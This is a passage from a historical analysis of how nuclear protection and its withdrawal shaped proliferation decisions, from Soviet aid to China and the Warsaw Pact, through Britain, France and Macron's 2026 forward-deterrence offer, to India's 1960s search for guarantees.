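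Mao Zedong asked Nikita Khrushchev for help building nuclear weapons when Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954. Khrushchev was surprised and told Mao to spend the money on China's economy, since Soviet nuclear weapons already protected China. This was close to a direct offer of protection in exchange for restraint, and Mao did not accept it. Khrushchev was still fighting rivals for the Soviet leadership and wanted Mao's support, so he offered a small research reactor for peaceful purposes. Three months later, the Chinese leadership approved a secret weapons programme. It then accepted Soviet help with reactors, uranium prospecting and training, all officially for civilian use.

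Khrushchev needed Mao again in June 1957, when his rivals tried to remove him. Mao backed him, and on 15 October the two governments signed an agreement on military technology. The Soviet Union promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles and help in designing a test site. Shen and Xia believe that Khrushchev personally decided on this in return for Mao's support. The Soviet Union, as guarantor, was giving its ally weapons technology in exchange for loyalty, which included diplomatic support. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s while pressing on with its own nuclear programme.

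Moscow withheld some weapons technology. Soviet weapons scientists could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and each could discuss only the part he had worked on. The first missiles to arrive were R-2s, an improved version of the German V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired.

### The cancellation

In August 1958 China began shelling Jinmen, an island just off its coast that the American-backed government on Taiwan held. China had not consulted Moscow, its guarantor, which now faced entrapment in a possible war with the United States that it had no part in starting. Khrushchev also had a smaller grievance, which was that the Chinese had kept an American Sidewinder missile that landed in China without exploding for months before handing it over to the Soviets with a crucial part of its guidance system missing.

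Khrushchev made two public statements during the crisis that extended Soviet nuclear protection to China. Shen and Xia interpret them as an attempt to return to offering protection instead of technology. The statements did little to reassure Beijing. In September 1963, when the quarrel had become public, the Chinese government said that Soviet leaders had spoken up only once they knew there was no danger of nuclear war. If that was right, Moscow took no risk in making the promise, and the Chinese could learn little from it about what Moscow would do in a worse crisis. But the accusation also suited the Chinese government, which wanted to justify its own bomb, and Mao had wanted one before the Soviet Union promised any protection.

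The Soviet Union never delivered the teaching model of an atomic bomb that it had promised China. The model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while officials waited for an order. On 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that delivering it might wreck the talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban, and suggested revisiting the question in two years. China code-named its first bomb 596, after the year and month of the letter.

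By late August 1960, all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left China. Only nine of the thirty industrial projects that Moscow had promised were complete, and the Chinese had to redo much of the work on the others. China still tested its first nuclear device in October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have done so that year without the earlier Soviet help.

### What Moscow learned

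Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the cancellation a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow with no leverage over it. A guarantor can withdraw protection at any time, but the ally's engineers keep what they have learned. The United States was more successful in South Korea because it threatened Park Chung-hee before he had bought a reprocessing plant, when he still had a great deal to lose by going on.

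The Soviet Union did not repeat its 1957 offer. It continued to build reactors for its allies, but it kept enrichment and reprocessing at home and required customers for its power reactors to return their spent fuel, which contained plutonium. These terms were stricter than those the United States gave Japan.

China's experience also suggests that some states would refuse protection on almost any terms. Mao wanted to lead a great power, and accepting Soviet protection would have made China a permanent junior partner. By January 1964, the Soviet Union had itself become a nuclear threat to China. Selvage (2001) reports in *The Warsaw Pact and Nuclear Nonproliferation* that Khrushchev told Poland's leader that month he would order a nuclear strike if Chinese forces crossed the Soviet border.

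### Soviet warheads in Eastern Europe

Moscow kept much tighter control in Europe. Under secret agreements in the 1960s, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary provided depots for Soviet nuclear warheads, and the large Soviet force in East Germany had its own depots. Polish and Czechoslovak units had missiles and aircraft that could have carried some of these warheads in a war. Soviet troops guarded and maintained the warheads, and very few local officials knew where they were.

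Moscow never gave its allies access to the weapons or a part in nuclear planning, according to PIR Center, though its arrangements with them formally resembled NATO's nuclear sharing. Poland had no equivalent of West Germany's seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, even though Soviet plans for a war in Europe made Polish territory an obvious target.

The allies had seen in 1962 how little Moscow consulted them. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, finds no sign that Moscow asked their opinion about putting missiles in Cuba, or even told them it was doing so. They learned about the missiles when the American government revealed them, and the Warsaw Pact then went on alert.

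It is hard to say whether this arrangement reassured the allied governments, because they could not safely complain. They probably believed that the Soviet Union would fight over Eastern Europe, since its army was there and it wanted the territory as a buffer. They worried instead about what Moscow might do without consulting them.

### Why Poland and East Germany wanted the treaty

Poland and East Germany had no realistic prospect of getting their own nuclear weapons, but they had a strong interest in preventing West Germany from getting them. Poland's western territories had been German until 1945, and Bonn did not accept the border as final or recognise East Germany as a state.

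In October 1963, Khrushchev told his allies that he would settle for a treaty that left NATO's nuclear arrangements unchanged. Poland's communist leader, Władysław Gomułka, was appalled. He called an emergency meeting of the party leadership, then telephoned Khrushchev to say that a letter of objection was on its way. When Khrushchev heard that the letter concerned China and Germany, he told Gomułka to send it to the Chinese.

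In his letter, which Selvage prints, Gomułka objected that West Germany would pay 40 per cent of the cost of the Multilateral Force, NATO's proposed jointly owned fleet. He argued that this would make West Germany the second power in NATO and allow it to practise "nuclear blackmail" against the East. He also thought the Americans wanted a treaty mainly to set the Soviet Union and China against each other. He wrote that the Soviet Union should form a joint nuclear force with China if NATO went ahead with its fleet.

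East Germany's leader, Walter Ulbricht, was willing to accept a treaty without an explicit ban on joint forces. He cared more about winning recognition for his state. He also complained that Moscow had let its propaganda against the fleet die down.

Khrushchev did not change his position. At a secret meeting in January 1964 he seemed to accept the American argument that the proposed NATO nuclear fleet would keep the West Germans from building their own weapons. That July he sent his son-in-law, the newspaper editor Alexei Adzhubei, to Bonn. Adzhubei told Franz Josef Strauss that Moscow would just as soon give the Germans a hundred hydrogen bombs and let them "mop up the Chinese". The remark was casual talk over beer, but Polish intelligence had recorded some of Adzhubei's conversations on the trip, and Gomułka protested to Moscow.

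Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October. China tested a nuclear bomb two days later, so a treaty could no longer stop it from acquiring one. The new Soviet leaders soon adopted Gomułka's position that a treaty had to rule out joint nuclear forces, and they held to it until the Americans gave up the fleet. Gomułka's objections were only part of the reason. Selvage also points to the Chinese test and to growing opposition to the fleet within NATO. Still, Poland, a supposed satellite, had objected to a Soviet concession on nuclear weapons, and the final treaty was closer to what it had asked for.

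These two states' compensation was the Non-Proliferation Treaty itself. They had no option of acquiring nuclear weapons to give up, and the treaty legally barred the weapon they feared most.

### Romania's separate course

Romania had more freedom. Soviet troops had left in 1958, and Moscow kept no nuclear warheads there. Romania was the ally most openly worried about entrapment. In October 1963, according to the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff, its foreign minister privately told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Romania would stay neutral if Moscow started a nuclear war, as it nearly had over Cuba. The minister wanted Washington to take Romania off its target list.

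At a Warsaw Pact summit in January 1965, the Romanians refused to support a draft non-proliferation treaty until China had been consulted. Pact decisions had to be unanimous, so their refusal amounted to a veto. Leonid Brezhnev, the new Soviet leader, replied that Moscow would take its own draft to the United Nations.

Romania may have wanted to keep the option of acquiring nuclear weapons. In March 1967 its prime minister, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, met Soviet leaders to discuss the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The historian Eliza Gheorghe, cited by the Wilson Center, has used the Romanian minutes to show that he did not want to "tie [Romania's] hands" by giving up the possibility of a nuclear weapon. Romania still signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature. Seven weeks later the Soviet Union and other Warsaw Pact countries invaded Czechoslovakia. Romania's leader, Nicolae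 Ceaușescu, had refused to take part and feared that his country might be invaded next.

In 1992, Romania's post-Ceaușescu government told the International Atomic Energy Agency that Romanian scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, 60,000 times as much. The laboratory work broke inspection rules but left Romania very far from a weapon. It suggests that Ceaușescu had not fully ruled out nuclear weapons, despite Soviet protection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

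On the whole, the presence of Soviet troops seems to explain nuclear restraint in Eastern Europe better than Soviet promises of protection do. China, Romania and North Korea had no Soviet garrisons, and all three at least explored nuclear weapons, whereas the allies under Soviet occupation did not. Bulgaria is a partial exception because it had neither a garrison nor a weapons programme, but its leaders were unusually loyal to Moscow.

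### North Korea loses its protector

The Soviet Union signed a defence treaty with North Korea in July 1961. Like the Chinese treaty, it promised to use all available means to help against an attack. It did not require North Korea to forgo nuclear weapons, and North Korea did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until seventeen years after that treaty opened for signature.

By the mid-1980s American satellites had spotted a reactor under construction at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, and Washington asked Moscow to bring its ally into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in December 1985, the same month that the Soviet Union agreed to supply it with nuclear power stations. The promised compensation was therefore electricity, since North Korea already had Soviet protection and gave up nothing new to keep it. Moscow never built the power stations, and North Korea did not admit inspectors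 under a full safeguards agreement until 1992.

In 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised that his government would under no circumstances change its position on South Korea, which it did not recognise. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, gave the North Koreans his word as a communist. By December 1988 they were suspicious, and at a meeting that month their foreign minister, Kim Yong-nam, called a rumoured plan to recognise Seoul a betrayal of socialism, according to an aide's record (Stepanov-Mamaladze, 1988, in *Diary of Teimuraz Stepanov-Mamaladze*).

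Gorbachev met South Korea's president in San Francisco in June 1990. In September Shevardnadze flew to Pyongyang, ostensibly to consult North Korea about recognising South Korea, though Moscow had already decided to do so. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder and leader, refused to see him. According to the Wilson Center, Shevardnadze instead faced an angry tirade from Kim Yong-nam.

In *Excerpts from Recollections by the Former Soviet Ambassador in North Korea*, Kapto (1996), the ambassador at the time, summarises a memorandum that Kim Yong-nam read out and handed to Shevardnadze. In it, North Korea argued that recognising Seoul would in effect cancel the 1961 treaty. North Korea said it would then have to develop weapons to counter the American nuclear weapons in the South and leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also threatened to recognise Soviet republics that were declaring their sovereignty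 and to support Japan's claim to Soviet-held islands. Moscow recognised South Korea at the end of the month.

North Korea's memorandum is the clearest statement by any Soviet ally that its restraint depended on protection. It is weaker evidence that losing that protection caused the North Korean bomb. The Yongbyon reactor had been running since 1986, and work on a plant to extract its plutonium was well under way by 1990. The memorandum cited American nuclear weapons in South Korea as the reason for building North Korea's own, but the programme continued after the American weapons were withdrawn in 1991. It is likely that North Korea had wanted at least the option of a bomb for years, and that losing Soviet protection made the option more urgent and ended the influence of the one government that might have dissuaded it. Russia let the 1961 treaty lapse in 1996, but it had already abandoned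 North Korea by then and could no longer use the threat of doing so as leverage.

Syria followed a similar sequence, but the evidence that Soviet support kept it from seeking nuclear weapons is weaker and rests mainly on timing. Syria signed a friendship treaty with Moscow in 1980, and Soviet crews manned some of its air defences after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. It began building a secret reactor with North Korean help around 2001, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Israel bombed the reactor in 2007. However, the 1980 treaty promised consultation and military cooperation without a clear duty to fight, and Syria had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, 11 years before it had that promise. Syria was also poor during the years of Soviet support, and no supplier was willing to sell it a suitable reactor.

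### Did the superpowers collude?

Both superpowers restrained their own allies, and each wanted the other to do the same. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) argues that this cooperation made the Non-Proliferation Treaty work. On this account, most states complied voluntarily because the bargain suited them. Coercing the rest required Washington and Moscow to work together, somewhat as two dominant firms run a cartel. The paper also argues that both had learned from earlier cases how badly an ally's acquisition of nuclear weapons could disrupt an alliance.

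A made-up example shows why each superpower might need the other's cooperation. Suppose that a superpower loses 2 units, in money and in quarrels, by restraining its allies. If it lets them build bombs, it loses 1 unit of influence over them. If its rival's allies build bombs, it loses 3 units.

| | The rival restrains its allies | The rival lets them build |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains its own allies** | loses 2 | loses 5 |
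| **It lets them build** | loses 1 | loses 4 |

Whatever its rival does, each superpower loses less by letting its own allies build nuclear weapons. However, each loses 4 if both do this and only 2 if both restrain their allies, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint requires each side to believe that the other will keep the deal and to be able to retaliate if it does not.

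West Germany fits this account well, because Moscow's acceptance of nuclear sharing and Washington's decision to give up the fleet probably depended on each other. The 1985 deal with North Korea also fits, since Moscow offered its ally reactors at Washington's request, ten years after Washington had stopped South Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons.

China is relevant here only as the early experience that taught Moscow to cooperate with the United States. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out Khrushchev on action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. He still hoped that a treaty would put pressure on Beijing, but he would not join the Americans in attacking another communist state. By then he also had no aid left to withhold, so superpower cooperation came too late.

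The argument is weakest in Eastern Europe, because Moscow would have kept bombs from its allies there whatever the Americans did. A Hungarian bomb in 1956 might have made the invasion impossible. In the example's terms, letting these allies build would have harmed Moscow by far more than 1 unit, so it faced no dilemma. Poland and East Germany also wanted a stricter treaty than Khrushchev did, so it is hard to say that Moscow coerced them. Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join the treaty or broke its rules, and they conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation. The Soviet cases support a narrower version of the theory, in which collusion mattered most for the few states that had both the freedom and the means to build a bomb.

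### Russia's weapons in Belarus and its new treaty with North Korea

The Soviet Union withdrew its warheads from Eastern Europe as the Cold War ended, and after it dissolved in 1991, Russia took back those in the other former republics. Belarus sent the last of its inherited warheads to Russia in 1996. In March 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would again station short-range nuclear weapons in Belarus. Belarusian crews have trained to deliver them with their own aircraft and missile launchers, while Russia says it keeps control of the warheads. Putin defended the arrangement by saying that the United States had done the same in Europe for decades. Russian diplomats had called the American practice a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2015.

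Russia's stationing of nuclear weapons in Belarus ties the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, closer to Moscow and puts pressure on NATO. Lukashenko has depended heavily on Moscow since mass protests against his rule in 2020. The deployment has little to do with preventing a Belarusian bomb, since Belarus had shown no sign of wanting one. In December 2024 the two governments added a treaty of mutual security guarantees that covers nuclear weapons.

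Putin's treaty with North Korea, which he and Kim Jong Un signed in Pyongyang in June 2024, breaks more sharply with the past. Its fourth article revives the promise of 1961. If an armed invasion puts either country in a state of war, the other must provide military help without delay and with all means in its possession. The treaty does not require North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. Three months earlier, Russia had used its veto to end the work of the United Nations experts who monitored sanctions on the North Korean programme. Moscow had offered reactors in 1985 to bring North Korea into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2024 it restored its protection of a nuclear-armed North Korea and received shells and soldiers for the war against Ukraine.

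## Britain and France: protected allies that built their own weapons

Two of America's treaty allies tested nuclear weapons during the Cold War, Britain in October 1952 and France in February 1960. China was the only Soviet ally to do so. Britain and France were founding members of NATO and hosted American forces, so the American guarantee to them was about as firm as any the United States gave.

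### Britain decided before it had a guarantee

A small group of British ministers approved building an atomic bomb in January 1947, more than two years before the North Atlantic Treaty was signed. The programme was well under way by 1949, so the treaty's guarantee could only have persuaded Britain to abandon it.

The British also regarded the bomb as partly their own invention. In 1940 and 1941 scientists in Britain showed that a uranium bomb was feasible, and in 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt merged their countries' projects. British physicists then worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred American officials from sharing nuclear secrets with any other country. British leaders felt cheated, and their scientists already knew much of what a bomb required.

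Status was another motive. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, reportedly told colleagues in October 1946 that he did not want the Americans to talk to any successor of his the way their secretary of state had just talked to him, and that Britain had to have the bomb whatever it cost. The story comes from an official's later recollection, so the wording may not be exact.

In 1949 the American and British governments discussed something like compensation, in which Britain would scale back its own nuclear programme and receive some American-made bombs. The talks collapsed in early 1950, after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and spied for Moscow.

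Britain had built its bomb before the Suez crisis, but the crisis affected its later policy. In November 1956 Washington refused to support the pound, which made Britain and France halt their attack on Egypt, while Moscow hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris. The British concluded that they should never again be so at odds with the Americans. In 1958, after Sputnik, Congress relaxed the McMahon Act, and Britain and the United States began sharing weapons designs.

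### France's wars outside Europe

France drew the opposite conclusion from Suez. Within weeks, its defence ministry and atomic energy agency agreed to prepare for a test explosion. Secret work had already begun in December 1954 under Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France. Earlier that year, Washington had declined to bomb the Vietnamese forces besieging the French at Dien Bien Phu, and France had lost Indochina. In April 1958 Prime Minister Félix Gaillard ordered a test for early 1960, and Charles de Gaulle kept to that schedule after returning to power in June.

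France had learned from Indochina and Suez that the Americans might not support it in wars that NATO's guarantee did not cover. The usual explanation, that France did not believe an American president would risk an American city for a French one, fits these dates badly, because in 1954 the Soviet Union had few means of reaching American cities. It better explains why de Gaulle went on to build a full force of bombers, missiles and submarines.

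France was still fighting in Algeria when it tested its first bomb there, in the desert. The war gave de Gaulle a domestic reason to want a national deterrent, although France's defeat in 1962 came too late to have caused the decision to build one. In April 1961 several generals in Algiers revolted against him. He told President Kennedy a few weeks later that officers who served under international command had stopped feeling answerable to their own government.

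### What de Gaulle told Kennedy

The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records that de Gaulle supported the alliance but thought NATO's military organisation was out of date. He argued that when the allies created that organisation, the United States had practically the only nuclear weapons and the European powers were weak. By 1961 the Soviets and Americans could destroy each other, and France had recovered some strength and ambition.

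De Gaulle said an American president would therefore find it extremely difficult to use nuclear weapons, particularly if the Soviets attacked Europe with conventional forces alone. The United States also had commitments in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Short-range nuclear weapons did not solve the problem, because if both sides used only those, they would devastate Europe and leave Russia and America untouched. He also doubted that anyone would stop at short-range weapons.

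De Gaulle thought the Americans would use nuclear weapons only if they felt their own territory directly threatened, and that the same would be true of the Soviets, and of France once it had such weapons. When Kennedy insisted that Europe's defence and America's were the same thing, de Gaulle replied, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," and then asked at what moment the weapons would be used. He added that in Kennedy's place he would not know either.

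He also argued on political grounds that people would not obey a state that did not defend them, and that France therefore needed its own defence even if the American guarantee was sound.

This American record does not include de Gaulle asking whether Kennedy would sacrifice New York for Paris, though he may have asked it in another conversation. Hindustan Times' *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, repeats the popular version of the meeting, in which de Gaulle asked the question and got no reply. Kennedy did reply to the argument. He said that losing Europe's people and resources would mean defeat for the United States, and that he kept troops there so that any Soviet attack would automatically be an attack on Americans. He said raising the threshold for nuclear use was meant to stop a local clash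 over Berlin from setting off weapons that individual battalions held by then.

His best reply was to ask why the Germans would trust France if France could not trust America to use nuclear weapons on its behalf. De Gaulle answered that "the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic", so France might feel more closely tied to Germany's defence than America did to France's. This is a reasonable answer about Germany, but it is hard to reconcile with his remark that France, too, would use its weapons only for its own territory.

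### McNamara's case against small forces

A year later, in June 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara publicly attacked independent allied nuclear forces in his *“No Cities” Speech*, calling them "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He argued that using a small force against the cities of a major nuclear power would be "tantamount to suicide", while using it against military targets would hardly affect the war. He added that an enemy who thought the owner might use such a force alone would have a reason to destroy it first.

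He envisioned a war in which the United States would strike Soviet military targets first and spare the cities, giving the Soviets a reason to spare Western cities. A French attack on Moscow would remove their reason to spare any Western city.

The argument about vulnerability was strong at the time, because an enemy could have hit the airfields of France's first nuclear bombers, which went on alert in 1964. It became much weaker in 1972, when the first French missile submarine went on patrol. The argument about suicide still applies, but it also applies to the United States. In a later interview published by the National Security Archive, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he had concluded within a few months of taking office in 1961 that using nuclear weapons was suicide. Around the time Kennedy was reassuring de Gaulle, McNamara was coming to share de Gaulle's view of what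 an American president would face.

French strategists replied that a weaker state can deter a stronger one without being able to defeat it, as long as it can inflict a loss greater than the value of conquering it. In terms of the deterrence inequality, a smaller C is enough when G is only the value of conquering France, and p should be high because France would be fighting for its survival. This is a good argument for a French bomb to protect France, but a much weaker one for relying on that bomb to protect France's neighbours.

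### Missiles for Britain

McNamara explained soon after his speech that he had not meant Britain, which already coordinated its bombers' targets with the Americans. Britain had given up its own long-range missile in 1960 and was counting on Skybolt, an American missile for those bombers. Washington cancelled Skybolt in late 1962. In December the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, met Kennedy at Nassau and got Polaris, a better missile, for British submarines. Britain would make the warheads. It would assign the force to NATO, except when its government decided that supreme national interests were at stake.

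Macmillan had persuaded Kennedy that the British government might fall without a replacement for Skybolt, and that Washington owed him a replacement because Britain had provided a base in Scotland for American submarines. Since 1958, American law had allowed help with weapons design only for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, which in practice meant Britain.

American officials had considered helping France too. Farley's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records a May 1960 discussion of a step that would have given France an independent capability much sooner. The secretary of state was sure that the British and Germans would oppose it, and another official expected the smaller allies to be uneasy. By 1962 the United States was instead offering its allies guidelines on nuclear use and more information. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville,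 was unsure whether any of this was new, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962).

After Nassau, Kennedy offered France similar terms, which de Gaulle refused in January 1963. The offer was of little use to him because France had no submarines or warheads suitable for Polaris missiles, and he did not want to assign a French force to NATO.

American policy on protected allies' nuclear weapons therefore depended partly on whether the United States expected to influence how they were used. It tolerated and then supplied Britain's force, which it expected to influence, and opposed France's, which it could not. Allies that had started early also did better. Britain qualified for help because it had already built a bomb, while West Germany, which had pledged not to build one, was offered a share in a jointly owned fleet and later received a seat on a planning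 group. The NPT put this advantage into law by recognising only states that had tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. German conservatives complained, with some justification, that their country had second-class status.

France also shows a limit of alliance coercion. In 1966 de Gaulle took French forces out of NATO's military command and told the Americans to remove their bases, but France stayed in the alliance and kept its protection. Washington could hardly have withdrawn that protection, since any defence of West Germany would have protected France too. In 1974 NATO's governments declared that the British and French nuclear forces contributed to the alliance's deterrence, and by then the Nixon administration was secretly helping French missile designers.

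### Northwood and Île Longue

French governments have long hinted that their nuclear weapons protect more than France. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l’épreuve d’un nouvel ordre européen*, traces the idea to a 1972 defence white paper and notes that attempts to discuss it with European partners after the Cold War mostly achieved little.

Britain was the first to respond seriously. In the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), Britain and France state that their nuclear forces are independent "but can be coordinated", and that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both. This promise allows for a non-nuclear response, as PISM's *France, UK to Coordinate on Nuclear Deterrence*, a Polish analysis, also notes. The two countries also created a joint Nuclear Steering Group. According to IISS (2025), a London research institute, France had never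 before said publicly that it could coordinate its nuclear forces with anyone.

President Emmanuel Macron went further on 2 March 2026, in a speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. He said he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and that France would stop publishing the total (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République*, 2026). Outside estimates put the total at about 290. CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026) calls the increase the first since 1992.

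He also offered allies "forward deterrence". They can take part in French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and France may temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their bases. Spreading the aircraft across Europe would make them harder to destroy. In return, he wants the allies to help build early-warning systems, air defences and long-range conventional missiles.

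Macron ruled out sharing the decision to use nuclear weapons, its planning or its execution, all of which belong to the French president. France alone will also decide what counts as its vital interests. Macron said there would be no guarantee "in the strict sense", because a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce an adversary's uncertainty. France does not plan to station warheads abroad either, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026). NATO's nuclear sharing and its Nuclear Planning Group offer allies more than this.

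The first eight countries to join were Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. Norway and Finland followed. Italy declined, and the Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, are not members. France deals with each partner through a separate steering group, so the partners' defence officials call one another to compare what the French have told them.

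Military cooperation with France has moved quickly. French aircraft trained with German fighters in July, and in October British Typhoons escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike. Ruitenberg's *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time* (2026) quotes an analyst who called this a revolution for a force that had operated alone since the 1960s. Defence24's *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces* (2026) reports that Swedish Gripens joined a similar exercise in November, without nuclear weapons. On 2 December the Netherlands and France agreed on a framework for cooperation, which Xinhua's *La France et les Pays-Bas annoncent le renforcement de leur coopération* (2026) describes as complementary to the Dutch role in NATO's nuclear mission.

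Macron presented the scheme partly as a way to prevent proliferation, arguing that Europeans who feel safer will be less tempted to build their own weapons. American officials once made the same argument to France. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) also lists preventing proliferation among the scheme's aims.

### Is a smaller, nearer arsenal more believable?

Macron's adviser Xavier Chatel updates de Gaulle's argument about the Rhine. He says France has more at stake than the United States because it shares a continent, an economy and a society with its neighbours. French Rafales also carry cruise missiles that have a better chance of reaching major Russian cities than the American bombs in Europe do. Nicole Grajewski, a Russia specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks this makes the French force more threatening in some ways than the American bombs, which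 she regards mainly as political reassurance.

But being closer also makes France more vulnerable. It is a small country with much of its population and government around Paris, and a few warheads could destroy it. Its doctrine also gives it fewer choices, because France rejects a gradual nuclear response and would fire a single warning shot before a full strike. An attacker might believe that threat if its army were approaching the Rhine, but doubt it if the fight were over a town in eastern Poland. Grajewski says it is unclear whether the Russians believe France would risk Paris for Warsaw. De Gaulle's argument from geography is even weaker for Finland, which is closer to St Petersburg than to any part of France.

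French politics adds another doubt. Marine Le Pen's far-right party leads the polls for the presidential election in spring 2027. It has implicitly endorsed forward deterrence, but Bruno Tertrais expects that a president from the party would make France less credible to both Russia and France's allies. Europeans who turned to France because they were unsure about the American president would then be unsure about the French president too.

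France can add to deterrence without being more credible than the United States. In the earlier example, an attacker secretly values a piece of territory at 60 units. A 5 per cent chance of an American response that would inflict a loss of 1,000 does not deter it, because the expected loss is only 50. Suppose a French strike would inflict a loss of 400 and also has a 5 per cent chance of happening. If the two governments decide separately and the losses add up, the expected loss rises to 70, which is enough to deter the attack. But if Washington does less because of the French force, and the chance of an American response falls to 3 per cent, the total drops back to 50 and the attack goes ahead.

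The French contribution is therefore most useful while the American guarantee lasts, when the allies need it least. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls forward deterrence valuable but argues that its success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. Vipin Narang says it is probably better than nothing but no substitute for American protection, and that the French say so too. Britain could not easily fill the gap, because it has relied on American missiles to carry its warheads since the Nassau agreement.

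## India, Taiwan and Ukraine: states without a binding guarantee

India looked for protection against China in the 1960s, found no promise that it trusted, and tested a nuclear device in May 1974. China had defeated India in a border war in autumn 1962, and that December the Hindu nationalist Jana Sangh party demanded in parliament that India build a nuclear bomb. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic programme, asked Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru to authorise a nuclear test in Ladakh, on the Chinese border. Nehru died in May 1964, five months before China's first nuclear test.

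### Shastri looks for an umbrella

Bhabha told the Americans that India could build a bomb in 18 months. The US embassy also heard second-hand that he thought India could make fifty within five years of its first explosion. Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, decided against nuclear weapons before his party met to debate the question. He planned to rely instead on guarantees from the United States and the Soviet Union, an idea that the Indian Express's *Shastri gets his way on nuclear policy* (2012) calls "tentative and half-baked".

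Within days of the Chinese test, President Johnson promised that countries without nuclear weapons would have "strong support against some threat of nuclear blackmail". A footnote in the US State Department records shows that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed with offering such general assurances. A specific promise to India met more resistance. Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001) describes how the American ambassador, Chester Bowles, suggested a "quiet understanding" that would give India a nuclear umbrella like Japan's. The Joint Chiefs opposed a joint guarantee with the Soviet Union, and the senior diplomat Llewellyn Thompson also wanted Bowles warned against a specific American guarantee.

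India's policy of non-alignment, under which it refused to join either superpower's alliance, was also an obstacle. Its ambassador in Washington explained in November 1964 that this policy prevented India from signing a firm defence agreement with the United States. When Shastri raised the subject in London a month later, he said that all non-nuclear countries needed a guarantee, not only India. The British were sympathetic and considered a Commonwealth nuclear force, partly to keep some influence in Asia as they withdrew their troops, but never created one.

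India did receive private encouragement. In February 1965 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told his envoy Averell Harriman to assure Shastri that the United States would not "stand by and watch India be threatened with nuclear destruction". There was some evidence for this, as an American aircraft carrier was already on its way to the Bay of Bengal at Nehru's request when the border war ended in November 1962.

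### What Jha brought home

In April 1967 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sent her secretary, L.K. Jha, to Moscow, Paris, Washington and London to see what the nuclear powers would put in writing. Jha (1967) reported in *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'* that the Soviet Union had offered a declaration and then revised it to meet Indian objections. He still found it weak because it said that the nuclear-armed permanent members of the Security Council "will have to act immediately", while India wanted the Soviet Union to say that it would act itself. The revised draft also added a mention of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

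On the American side, Rusk did not want to seek new Senate approval, so he preferred a promise that the United States could claim to have already made by joining the United Nations. Jha tried combining the two governments' drafts and added a categorical American pledge to "counter and nullify" a nuclear threat. Moscow rejected his text without explaining why.

Jha concluded that neither superpower would accept a legal duty beyond the UN Charter, because nobody could say how large the military and financial liability might be. He also saw that non-alignment was weakening the promise, because India was asking for a guarantee to every non-nuclear country, in any dispute, and the more countries a guarantee covered, the less precise its obligations would be. He thought both superpowers would take the strongest possible action against a Chinese attack on India in the near future, "guarantee or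 no guarantee".

Gandhi's adviser P.N. Haksar described the mission's aim even more broadly in *Draft Reply to Starred Question No. 341 on L.K. Jha* (1967), writing that India wanted to outlaw nuclear attacks on non-nuclear countries, as a treaty had outlawed poison gas. He insisted that India had not offered to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in exchange for a guarantee. But Jha doubted that Moscow would stay helpful if it believed India would not sign.

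In June, some members of parliament who suspected a secret deal asked whether the superpowers had proposed putting nuclear missiles on Indian soil to make a guarantee credible, and whether Jha had tentatively agreed. The foreign minister answered "No, Sir," according to the Parliament of India's *Oral Answers* (1967). By September, Deputy Prime Minister Morarji Desai was telling Rusk that he doubted such assurances would be effective. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Moscow had turned down a joint guarantee and that the Americans had persuaded Desai it was impractical.

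### Resolution 255

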